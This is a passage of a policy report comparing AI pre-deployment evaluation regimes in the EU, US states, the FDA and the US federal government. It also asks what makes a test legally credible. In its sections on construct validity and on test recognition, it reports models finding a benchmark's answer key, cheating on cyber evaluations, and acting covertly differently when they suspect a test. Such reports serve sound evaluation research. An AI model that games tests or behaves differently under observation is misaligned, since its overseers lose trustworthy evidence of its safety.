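The EU AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, these include any model trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. This threshold is a tenth of California's. The EU can also designate smaller models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and international rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank. The Act requires developers to evaluate these models, including by attacking them as an adversary might, and to assess and reduce their systemic risks.

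A developer can show that it meets these duties by following the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code's chapter on safety and security. Meta has not, so it must show by other means that it complies with the Act, and it may face more requests for information and for access to its models.

The Code covers four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. A signatory must assess each of them, but the Code sets no numeric pass marks like China's. It concentrates on whether the people doing the tests have what they need. Depending on the risk, this may include:

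- access to the model's internal activity and written reasoning, and to a version with few safeguards, so that refusals do not hide what the model can do;
- documents such as earlier test results and information about the training data;
- enough computing power, staff and engineering help;
- enough time before release, with a recommended minimum of 20 business days.

The developer should also bring in independent outside evaluators and give them adequate resources, unless the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one. This exception avoids repeating tests on minor updates, but whether it applies depends heavily on how the developer compares the two models.

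Before putting the model on the market, the signatory writes a Model Report for the AI Office describing the model, the signatory's assessment of its risks and the measures taken to reduce them. The signatory also decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, using criteria it has set in advance, and has committed not to go ahead if the risk is unacceptable. It does not need the AI Office's approval to release the model, and no official has to agree that the risk is acceptable. The Commission can intervene against a model later.

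The Code requires outside evaluators, but CSIS notes that the text of the Act does not, so a company that does not sign the Code may be able to comply with the Act without them. Signatories were expected to follow the Code from August 2025, and Kodama and Chen, writing in January 2026, gave August 2026 as the start of enforcement. There has been little time to see how much the Code's open-ended words, such as "adequate" and "appropriate", will require of developers.

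The Act's rules for uses are closer to a conventional product test. They apply to "high-risk" systems, which include tools for hiring, grading students or deciding on loans, and safety components in products such as machinery. Before such a system goes on sale, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks it against requirements including accuracy, robustness, data quality and human oversight. The provider cannot lawfully sell a system that does not meet them. For most of the listed uses, the provider may do the assessment itself. Products that already need an outside inspection, such as many medical devices, generally need one for their AI too.

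None of these high-risk duties applies yet. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026), an article for Auton AI News, reports that amendments in July 2026 moved the duties' start to December 2027 and August 2028. The earlier date is for listed uses such as hiring, and the later one for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

Because of the delay, the Act will not require assessments from most specialists who adapt a general-purpose model for one use until December 2027, though it already requires them from developers of the largest models. This is less worrying than the reverse, because in Laufer and colleagues' model, the weak rules that lowered safety applied only to the specialist.

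### California, New York and Illinois: developers must follow their own rules

Three American states have enacted laws on frontier models. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank the American Enterprise Institute, describes all three laws as built around transparency, incident reports and safety frameworks, which are the kind of company policy that METR compared. None of them requires a model to meet a threshold set by the state.

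California's law, SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and that had revenue of more than $500m in the previous year. They must assess the danger that a model could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carry out cyberattacks or serious crimes by itself, or escape the control of its developer or users. The legislature acknowledges in its findings (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that the state may then need more legislation.

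Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework on its website and comply with it. It must also publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially changed model (Fisher Phillips, *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*). The developer must disclose whether it used outside evaluators, but it does not have to use any. It must also send the state regular summaries, normally every three months, of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. The Chinese rules, by contrast, do not apply to a model until the public can use it.

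The effect of SB 53 depends on what each developer has promised. Suppose a developer's framework commits it to test whether a model gives real help with making a biological weapon, and to hold back any model that does. If the developer releases a model that fails the test, it breaks the law and faces a fine. But if the framework commits the developer only to "consider" further safeguards after such a result, it can consider them, decide against them and release the model lawfully. SB 53 gives the state no power to decide that the second framework is too weak to allow a release.

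*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when describing important actions, including pausing development, and several measured risk partly by comparison with their competitors.

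The low scores partly reflect a strict standard, since aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods. Scoring also involves judgement, and a company may do more than its framework promises. But a law that holds companies to their frameworks can enforce only what is in them, so vague wording matters even if the company is careful. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that adopted the best current practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Companies could therefore make much firmer commitments without waiting for new science.

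SB 53 could even discourage such commitments. A developer can be fined for breaking a precise promise, so a cautious lawyer might advise the company to promise less. But the law also makes every framework public, which puts pressure on developers to promise more, because customers, journalists and competitors' staff can compare the frameworks. The scores of Stelling and colleagues date from 2025, before the law took effect, so they cannot show which pressure is stronger. Scoring the current frameworks in the same way would be a fairly easy way to find out.

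California and New York both considered stricter requirements than they enacted. In September 2024 California's governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. A legislative analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes SB 53 as much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch". A July 2025 version of SB 53 added a requirement to hire an outside evaluator, but the final text omits it. New York's bill originally included a similar requirement, which legislators removed after what CSIS calls fierce opposition.

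There is a reasonable case for starting with required transparency. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that legislators who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, while waiting may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later rules by letting the companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own practices and disclose the results. AEI likewise calls required transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. On this view, SB 53 should be judged by whether it gives the state good enough information to write a better law. That is a much lower standard than making models safe, and the Carnegie report itself says California will need a stronger system for evaluating models.

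New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as similar to SB 53, except that it requires more detailed frameworks and faster incident reports, within 72 hours instead of 15 days for most incidents. The added detail may be important because it limits how vague a framework can be. Outside evaluation is optional under both laws.

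Illinois's governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 7 July 2026, and most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that it closely follows the laws of California and New York. But Illinois goes further by requiring frontier developers with revenue above $500m to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028, which neither of the other states requires, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* points out. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must have expertise in the safety of frontier models and no financial conflict of interest, and the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted report.

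CSIS counts the Illinois audit as mandatory third-party evaluation, but the law firms say the auditor judges whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act and whether its internal controls work. Without testing any models, an auditor might read test records, interview staff and check that the company followed its framework. A developer with a weak framework could pass the audit and still sell a dangerous model. The audit is also annual rather than tied to releases. Leading developers now release several models a year, so some could be on sale for months before an auditor reviews how the company handled them.

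An audit can still strengthen the incentive to do research. If a developer promises a test in its framework, an auditor can find out whether the developer ran it, which the public usually cannot. The Illinois law therefore makes existing promises more believable but does little to make developers promise more.

These state laws may not last. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override those it considers cumbersome. A developer that expects these efforts to succeed has less reason to spend money preparing for the Illinois audits of 2028.

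### Medical devices: approval for one use

Rules can be stricter when a government regulates one use of AI, such as medical software. In the United States, software counts as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The maker then needs clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it, unless it is one of some exempt low-risk products. The maker must state the intended use, and the FDA judges the evidence for that use.

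An early example is IDx-DR, a program that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Its maker sought permission to use it on adults with diabetes not already diagnosed with the eye disease. In a study of 900 patients at ten primary care sites, the program correctly identified about 87% of those who had more than a mild form of the disease and about 90% of those who did not. The FDA authorised it in April 2018. The authorisation did not cover other eye diseases, so the maker could not sell the program to detect glaucoma, for example, without new evidence.

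This works because the intended use determines what to measure. The FDA knew which patients the program was for and what a correct answer was, so it could weigh the harm of a missed case against the harm of a false alarm. A general-purpose model has no comparable set of patients or correct answers. A developer can test whether it helps with biological weapons or makes medical errors and still know little about how it will behave as a travel agent.

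A use-based rule also leaves gaps. A company needs the FDA's permission to sell a frontier model for reading X-rays, but usually not to sell the same model as a general assistant, even though some customers will ask it about their X-rays. Because the FDA looks at one product at a time, its requirement gives the maker of the X-ray tool a strong reason to study errors in reading X-rays, but gives the developer of the underlying model little reason to study cyberattacks or loss of control.

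Medical regulators have also had to deal with software that changes after approval, a problem for any AI test. Since December 2022, US law has let makers ask the FDA to approve a plan for future updates along with the device. The plan describes what may change and how the maker will check that the device still works. Updates within the plan do not need a new application, but a new intended use does. A mandate for frontier models could allow similar plans, though it would be harder to say in advance which changes to a general-purpose model are minor.

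### The US federal government: tests by agreement

The federal government does a good deal of pre-deployment testing but does not require it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department, has agreements with developers to evaluate models before release. The first were with Anthropic and OpenAI, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in 2026. CAISI evaluates what a model can do and what that means for national security. By May 2026 it had reported more than 40 assessments. This shows that developers are willing to hand over their models, but not whether any assessment changed or delayed a release.

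The White House briefly considered going further and requiring evaluations that could block a model's release. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its model Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of weaknesses in major operating systems by itself. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, then said the administration was studying an order under which such models would be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe".

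The order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 makes review voluntary. Companies may give officials access to a new model for a 30-day review before its public release, according to the Center for American Entrepreneurship's *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation*. That is about as long as the 20 business days that the EU's Code recommends for evaluators. The order also provides for a classified benchmark and a role for the National Security Agency (NSA). A developer cannot easily train its model on secret questions, which is an advantage over China's approach, in which the company writes its own. But outside researchers cannot check whether a secret test is any good.

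An accord of 29 September 2026 added outside auditors to the voluntary arrangement and set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for hiring them, a year before Illinois will require its first audits. In early December it was too soon to judge what the accord had changed, because the deadline had not passed and hiring an auditor is only the first step.

Under a voluntary arrangement, a developer that gets a bad result can still release its model, so failing has little of the consequence that makes a required test effective. The developer may hesitate, because officials would know the result and the company may want their goodwill or their business. But the developers most likely to take part are those that expect to do well or already care about safety, and a company worried about its results can decline to participate.

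The federal government can still restrict a model by other means. On 12 June 2026, ten days after the voluntary order, it used an export-control directive to block people who were not US citizens from accessing two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. A developer cannot prepare for such a directive as it would for a test, because there is no published standard to meet. It may learn that dangerous capabilities lead to restrictions, but not what research would have prevented them.

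The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Regime | Who must comply | What the evaluation covers | Who evaluates | When | Can a bad result stop release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, generative AI (in force) | Providers of services to the public | 31 content risks, with numeric pass marks | The company, then officials | Before launch; the company repeats it after important updates | Yes, officials can withhold acceptance |
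| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk (in force) | Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, and of some smaller ones | Systemic risks, such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control | The developer, usually with outside evaluators if it signed the Code | Before release and during use | The developer decides, by its own criteria |
| EU, high-risk uses (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Providers of AI for listed uses or regulated products | Accuracy, robustness, data quality, human oversight | The provider or an outside body | Before sale | Yes, for that use |
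| California (in force) | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500m in revenue | Catastrophic risks, by the developer's own methods | The developer; outsiders optional | Report due by the time of release | Only if the developer's framework commits it to stop |
| New York (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | As in California, with a more detailed framework | The developer; outsiders optional | Much as in California | As in California |
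| Illinois (from January 2027; audits from January 2028) | Large frontier developers | As in California, plus an audit of compliance | The developer; an independent auditor checks compliance | Audit once a year | As in California |
| US, medical devices (in force) | Makers of software for medical use | Safety and effectiveness for the intended use | The maker supplies evidence and the FDA judges it | Before sale, and again for a new use | Yes, for that use |
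| US federal government, frontier models (voluntary) | Nobody; developers may agree to take part | Capabilities that matter for national security | CAISI and other officials | Up to 30 days before release under the June order | No |

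## What makes an evaluation good enough to carry legal consequences?

A developer that loses months of sales because its model failed a test will look for faults in the test. If a model passes and then harms people, the public will look for faults too. An evaluation that can withstand both has to meet at least six conditions:

1. It measures the risk that the law names.
2. The evaluators try hard enough to draw out what the model can do.
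3. They have enough time and access.
4. Other evaluators could repeat the test and get much the same result.
5. The version they test is the version people will use.
6. Somebody fixed the threshold before seeing the result.

These six conditions matter for research as well as for fairness. A required test rewards safety research only to the extent that safe models pass more often than dangerous ones, and failing to meet any of the conditions can narrow that difference in pass rates.

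### Measuring the right thing, with enough effort

A test has construct validity if it measures the property it is supposed to measure. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a test that failed to do this. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a benchmark for web research, the model guessed which benchmark it was taking, found the answer key and used it. Its score therefore reflected its skill at finding the answer key as well as its skill at research.

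The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capability. Scores alone would not reveal the cheating, so evaluators also have to read the records of what a model did.

Weak elicitation causes the opposite error by making a model look less capable than it is. AISI found that letting an AI agent use more computing power changes its measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. An evaluator with a small budget could therefore clear a model that a criminal with a larger budget could use to do serious harm. If the law doesn't specify how much effort must go into elicitation, a developer that runs its own tests can improve its chance of passing by trying less hard to draw out the model's capabilities, which costs less than safety research or fitting the model to the test.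 A sensible minimum would be the effort that a well-funded attacker could afford.

Positive and negative results also deserve different weight. A model that breaks into a test network can do so under those conditions, even if elicitation was weak, but a failure may mean either that the model is incapable or that the evaluators missed what it can do.

### Three levels of access

Evaluators can see more or less of a model, and this limits what they can find. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three depths:

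- With **black-box** access, evaluators send the model questions and read its answers, sometimes with its written reasoning. They may also get a version without training to refuse harmful requests. This can reveal obvious dangers, but no set of questions covers more than a tiny part of what users might type, and black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding hidden behaviours that only a particular cue sets off.
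- With **grey-box** access, they also see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word, which allows more precise estimates from fewer trials. They can also train the model further on their own data, which may bring out abilities that ordinary questions miss.
- With **white-box** access, they can inspect and change all of the model's internal activity. They can then look for signs that it is lying or concealing an ability, even if its answers look harmless.

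Charnock and colleagues combine these depths with the information that a developer shares and the time it allows.

| Access level | What evaluators can do | What the developer tells them | Time | Where it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Question the model, with safeguards on or off | The model's standing instructions, topics in its training data, its safeguards, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
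| AL2 | Also train it on their own data and see probabilities | Also how the developer ran its own tests | At least 20 business days | Large gains in capability |
| AL3 | Also inspect and change its internal activity | Also a breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result |

A mandate that can block releases makes every release depend on the evaluation result, so under this scheme it calls for AL3. But in January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model, one whose internal parameters the developer keeps private. They considered AL2 clearly feasible for developers.

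Developers legitimately worry that evaluators with deeper access could leak trade secrets or ways around the model's safeguards. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of this risk, for example by keeping the model on their own servers and giving evaluators temporary accounts.

In practice, evaluations have often fallen short even of AL1. The EU's Code recommends at least 20 business days, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack time to design new tests or rerun failed ones. They may also have to take the developer's word for things they cannot check. For example, OpenAI gave METR a statement that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. These comparisons rely on public documents, and some developers may give evaluators more than they publicly disclose.

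### Repeating the result on the right version

The same model can succeed at a task in one attempt and fail in the next, so a single run is weak evidence of what it can do. In April 2026 AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it finished in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version finished in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

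That looks like a doubling, but ten attempts are too few to be sure. If both versions were equally capable, a gap this large would appear about a quarter of the time. Negative results are even weaker evidence. At the usual 95% confidence level, ten straight failures are consistent with a true success rate as high as 26%, and it takes 59 to show that the rate is below 5%. A law that lets a model pass after "no successes" should therefore specify the number of attempts.

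The newer version of Mythos Preview was probably more capable, because it also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no earlier model had completed. Since both versions had the same public name, a developer legally required to test "Claude Mythos Preview" could submit the weaker version and sell the stronger one while technically complying. A mandate therefore has to identify the exact version and say which changes require a new test.

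Testing the version that will be released conflicts with giving evaluators enough time. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model may change a good deal in the 20 business days before release, so evaluators who start early may test something quite different from the final product. A regulator could require the developer to freeze the model, which delays the release, or allow early testing and repeat a sample of the tests on the final version. Either way, evaluators need to test the model both with and without its safeguards. Tests with safeguards give results closer to what ordinary users will get, while tests without them show what an attacker could gain by defeating them.

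### Where to put the threshold

If nobody sets the threshold in advance, a developer can argue that a worrying result is acceptable, and an official can reject a reassuring one. OpenAI has a written threshold for "Critical" cyber capability, which a model reaches if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. Setting a threshold this way is much better than deciding afterwards, but people can still disagree about what counts as "many" or "hardened".

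In preliminary tests of its Astra model, OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level. Any law would have to deal with this kind of result, because the model would fail if the developer had to show that it was safe but pass if the regulator had to show that it was dangerous.

The choice of test can matter as much as the threshold. Irregular, an outside evaluator, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 63% of its easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the "elite" ones. The model did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the labels are a poor guide to what is difficult for an AI. The same model later solved AISI's hardest cyber test in every run that finished. If a law's only criterion were whether a model could solve "the hardest available test", the two evaluators would give opposite answers.

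Any threshold will produce mistakes. Suppose developers submit 100 models, of which 5 are dangerous, and the test catches 80% of the dangerous models but wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. On average, it flags 4 dangerous models and 9.5 safe ones, and misses one dangerous model. Only about 30% of the flagged models (4 of 13.5) are dangerous, because there are so many more safe models than dangerous ones.

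The regulator can move the threshold, but reducing one kind of mistake increases the other (all figures are invented):

| Threshold | Dangerous models caught | Dangerous models that pass | Safe models flagged | Share of flagged models that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient: catches 60%, wrongly flags 3% | 3 | 2 | 2.85 | 51% |
| Middle: catches 80%, wrongly flags 10% | 4 | 1 | 9.5 | 30% |
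| Strict: catches 95%, wrongly flags 30% | 4.75 | 0.25 | 28.5 | 14% |

The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Moving from the middle threshold to the strict one stops another 0.75 dangerous models and delays another 19 safe ones. The stricter threshold is worthwhile if missing a dangerous model does more harm than about 25 needless delays. The lenient threshold is best if a miss does less harm than about 7 needless delays. For a model that might help someone start a pandemic, the strict threshold looks right. Evaluators cannot determine the best threshold by testing alone, because the choice requires a judgement about how much risk the public should bear.

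The threshold also affects the reward for research. In the earlier example, failing cost a developer $300m. At the middle threshold, making a dangerous model safe raises its chance of passing from 20% to 90%, which is worth $210m. At the strict threshold, the chance rises from 5% to 70%, which is worth $195m, because many safe models fail too. At the lenient threshold, the improvement is worth $171m. A better test would increase the reward more than changing the threshold would. If it caught 95% of dangerous models and wrongly flagged only 5% of safe ones, the same research would be worth $270m, and both kinds of mistake would be rarer than at the middle threshold.

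A regulator can also retest the models it flags. If a second test is as accurate as the middle one and makes unrelated mistakes, the number of safe models held up falls from 9.5 to about 1, although another 0.8 dangerous models get through. But two tests may well make the same mistakes, especially if a model can recognise both as tests.

### Models that recognise a test

Models can often tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 records of tests from 333 records of real use. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

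Those models were answering a direct question, whereas a model at work may never consider whether it is being tested. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that Anthropic examined a model's internal activity and found signs that it recognised a test in about 26% of problems in a coding benchmark and 16% of a test of destructive behaviour, compared with under 1% of real conversations. Models mention their suspicions less often. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that they very rarely did so in its tests, though a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Sonnet 5 model voiced such suspicions significantly more than earlier models.

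When a model recognizes a test, the result is spoiled only if the model behaves differently because of it, and the evidence on whether models do so is mixed. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark covering tasks from chat to robot control, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which it seemed to suspect a test and in 39% of the other hazardous episodes. However, the two groups of episodes may have differed in other ways, and *SayDo* found that suspecting a test had no systematic effect on outcomes. In one episode, the model suspected a test, reasoned that refusing might be the correct answer, and carried out the unsafe instruction anyway.

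Experiments give stronger evidence, because researchers themselves change how aware the model is of being tested. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe work by OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research in which a model acted covertly more often when researchers suppressed its reasoning about being tested, and less often when they added such reasoning. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes another experiment in which the size and direction of the effect varied between models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 finding that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are in a test.

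Even an occasional difference between a model's behaviour in tests and in real use could overturn a finding that the model is safe. Vishwarupe and colleagues define the "evaluation differential" as the rate of a behaviour in tests minus its rate in real use. In their hypothetical example, a model schemes (pursues hidden aims) in 5% of tests, which seems to support a claim that it schemes in at most 10% of real cases. If the differential is −20 percentage points, the model schemes in 25% of real cases, and the claim is false.

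Repeating the same test makes the average more precise but no closer to the rate in real use. Evaluators have to compare behaviour in settings that look like tests with behaviour in settings that look like ordinary work. This is hard before release, when there is no ordinary use to copy.

*A Calibrated Instrument* reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. That was a reasonable scientific decision, but a mandate would need a rule on whether a model can be released when the evaluator reaches no finding. Allowing release would benefit developers whose models are good at spotting tests, while blocking it would give developers a strong reason to fund research on tests that models cannot recognise.

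### The UK's hardest cyber range

A cyber range is a simulated network that evaluators let a model attack. After the April test of Mythos Preview, AISI said that it "cannot say for sure" whether the model could defeat well-defended systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. It therefore built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no planted weakness for models to find. AISI wanted to see whether models could find their own way through a company network whose security design had been reviewed by experts, according to its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

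AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on 1 December that both OpenAI models had solved the cyber range without human help in every completed run. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

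AISI measures a model's cyber capability by how long human experts need to do the tasks it can complete reliably. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, if a cyber range takes five months to build, models will be able to handle tasks about twice as long by the time it is finished. A law that named a specific range would soon be out of date, so it is better to specify who must update the tests and how often.

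The conditions of the test also affected the result. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a mistake in the network's setup that let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards and some of the network's protections, and no human or AI defenders responded to the attack. Few real companies have a network like this, since most rely partly on cloud services. But better tools, a larger budget or a human guide might have made the models more successful.

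The setup error weakens the claim that these models can defeat a well-secured network from the outside. It weakens the comparison between models less, because GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the same range and never succeeded. AISI disclosed the error, so readers can adjust their conclusions. But if a regulator had blocked a release because of this test, the developer would have had a good argument for a rerun. Each rerun would take time, and the model would stay off the market until it finished or, under a weaker law, remain available.

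### Testing a model in general or for a particular setting

Some dangers are present in every product that uses a model. If the model can help someone build a biological weapon, it matters little whether they reach it through a tutoring app or a coding tool, so one test of the underlying model covers every product built on it. Other dangers depend on the setting. Slightly overconfident answers may be harmless when a model recommends films but lethal when it is used in an intensive care unit.

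Small differences in how people use a model can change its behaviour a good deal. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite an AISI study of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Models' sycophancy scores differed by 24 percentage points on AISI's scale depending on whether the user phrased the input as a question. A hospital would therefore want to know how a model responds to a doctor who states a wrong diagnosis, as well as to one who asks for advice.

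General tests may also be designed for the wrong user. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) argues that evaluators mostly have a typical healthy adult in mind, although many users are children, elderly or in distress. It mentions a voice assistant that told a ten-year-old to touch a coin to a live plug. An adult would probably have ignored this, so evaluators who considered only adults might have treated it as a minor error. The paper's evidence is a collection of incidents, which can show that such harms occur but not how often tests miss them.

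A law could easily confuse two questions about AI and power grids. The first is whether a model could help somebody attack the grid. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that models met every objective in eight scenarios when the consultancy Booz Allen tested them against industrial control equipment in an isolated laboratory. A ban on using untested models inside power stations would not reduce this danger, because an attacker can use a model without the station's permission. Models therefore need to be tested for this danger before general release. The second question is whether a power company can safely let a model run part of its own network, which requires a test with the company's equipment, staff and emergency procedures.

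When a test is designed for a specific setting, evaluators can say what a correct answer is, as the FDA could with the program for diabetic eye disease. But such tests must be repeated for each setting, and they cannot replace monitoring after release. Williams and Scurrell cite a finding that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for such monitoring.

A hospital test also puts most of the pressure on the company that adapts the model for hospitals, and that company may not be able to fix a fault in the underlying model. A government worried about both kinds of danger needs both tests.

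### Is the science too young?

A serious objection to a mandate is that a government should not stop a company from selling a product on the basis of measurements that experts distrust. Vishwarupe and colleagues themselves write of a "validity crisis" in AI evaluation, and the international network of government AI testing bodies was still discussing open questions in measurement when it met in Seoul in July 2026. A premature mandate could block safe models, give dangerous ones an official pass and lock today's methods into law.

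Supporters can reply that the science is young partly because so little depends on its results. Developers can give evaluators just a week because no law requires more. If a release depended on a credible result, developers would have a reason to pay for longer tests, deeper access and better methods, much as the Clean Air Act gave carmakers a reason to develop the catalytic converter.

The reply is convincing for problems that money and permission can solve, because evaluators already know how to run more attempts, use larger computing budgets and check the final version of a model. It is less convincing for test recognition, because nobody yet knows how to make a pre-release test that a capable model reliably mistakes for real use. A mandate also funds only the work that counts toward compliance. If it prescribes a fixed test, evaluators will earn money by repeating that test, and better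 methods will still need another source of funds. Governments can provide those funds without a mandate. AISI's Alignment Project, for example, had £27m for alignment research by February 2026 and was supporting 60 projects.

A government can act before every measurement is reliable by attaching different consequences to different results. The Zero Energy result is strong enough to justify requiring OpenAI to keep robust cyber safeguards on both Astra models. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on the same range would be a poor reason to let its developer remove such safeguards.

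## Who should run the evaluations, and who should decide on release?

A mandate has to specify who tests a model and who decides whether it can be released. In California and New York, the developer does both. The main bills before Congress in early December 2026 would all let the federal government stop a release, at least in an emergency, but they differ on who should do the testing.

Lawmakers have four main options for who tests a model: the developer, a government body, a private body licensed by the government, or outside evaluators working inside the company. The developer knows its model best but also has the strongest reason to want it to pass. Outsiders have less reason to be lenient, but they need access, skilled staff and funding, and whoever funds them may influence what they find.

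### Boeing and the 737 MAX

American aircraft certification shows what can go wrong when a regulator relies on a manufacturer to check its own product. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether a design is safe enough to fly, but it has long let approved employees of manufacturers do much of the checking. Boeing, for example, pays its approved employees, who sign documents on the FAA's behalf.

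Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilot. Boeing made the software much more powerful during development, and FAA specialists were never fully informed of the change. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from a single sensor repeatedly activated MCAS. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. In its final report on the aircraft (2020), the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure described a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the responding employees who did certification work for the FAA had perceived undue pressure.

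The FAA had the power to refuse approval at any point, but it could judge only what Boeing showed it. An AI regulator that could block releases would be in the same position if it read only developers' own test reports.

The crashes don't show that delegation always fails, since it was routine from February 2009 to April 2018, when no passenger died in a US airline crash. Delegation also saves money. The FAA's acting head told the Senate in March 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year to do all the work itself. Congress kept the system in its December 2020 reform but gave the FAA more control over which company employees could act for it and barred managers from interfering with them.

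Letting companies evaluate their own products is riskier for AI than for aircraft. Aviation regulators can check a manufacturer's work against detailed engineering standards and decades of accident reports, but AI regulators have little of either.

### How licensed verifiers would work

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would put private bodies between the developer and the government. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

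The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and sorts their developers by size. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue over the past three years and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must publish a safety framework and hire an auditor each year to check that it follows the framework, much as in Illinois. A "very large" developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. It must also hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a government-licensed private body, to judge whether the framework and the company's safety work are good enough. An IVO should therefore reject a company that faithfully follows a weak framework, even though an auditor could pass it.

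The system would work as follows:

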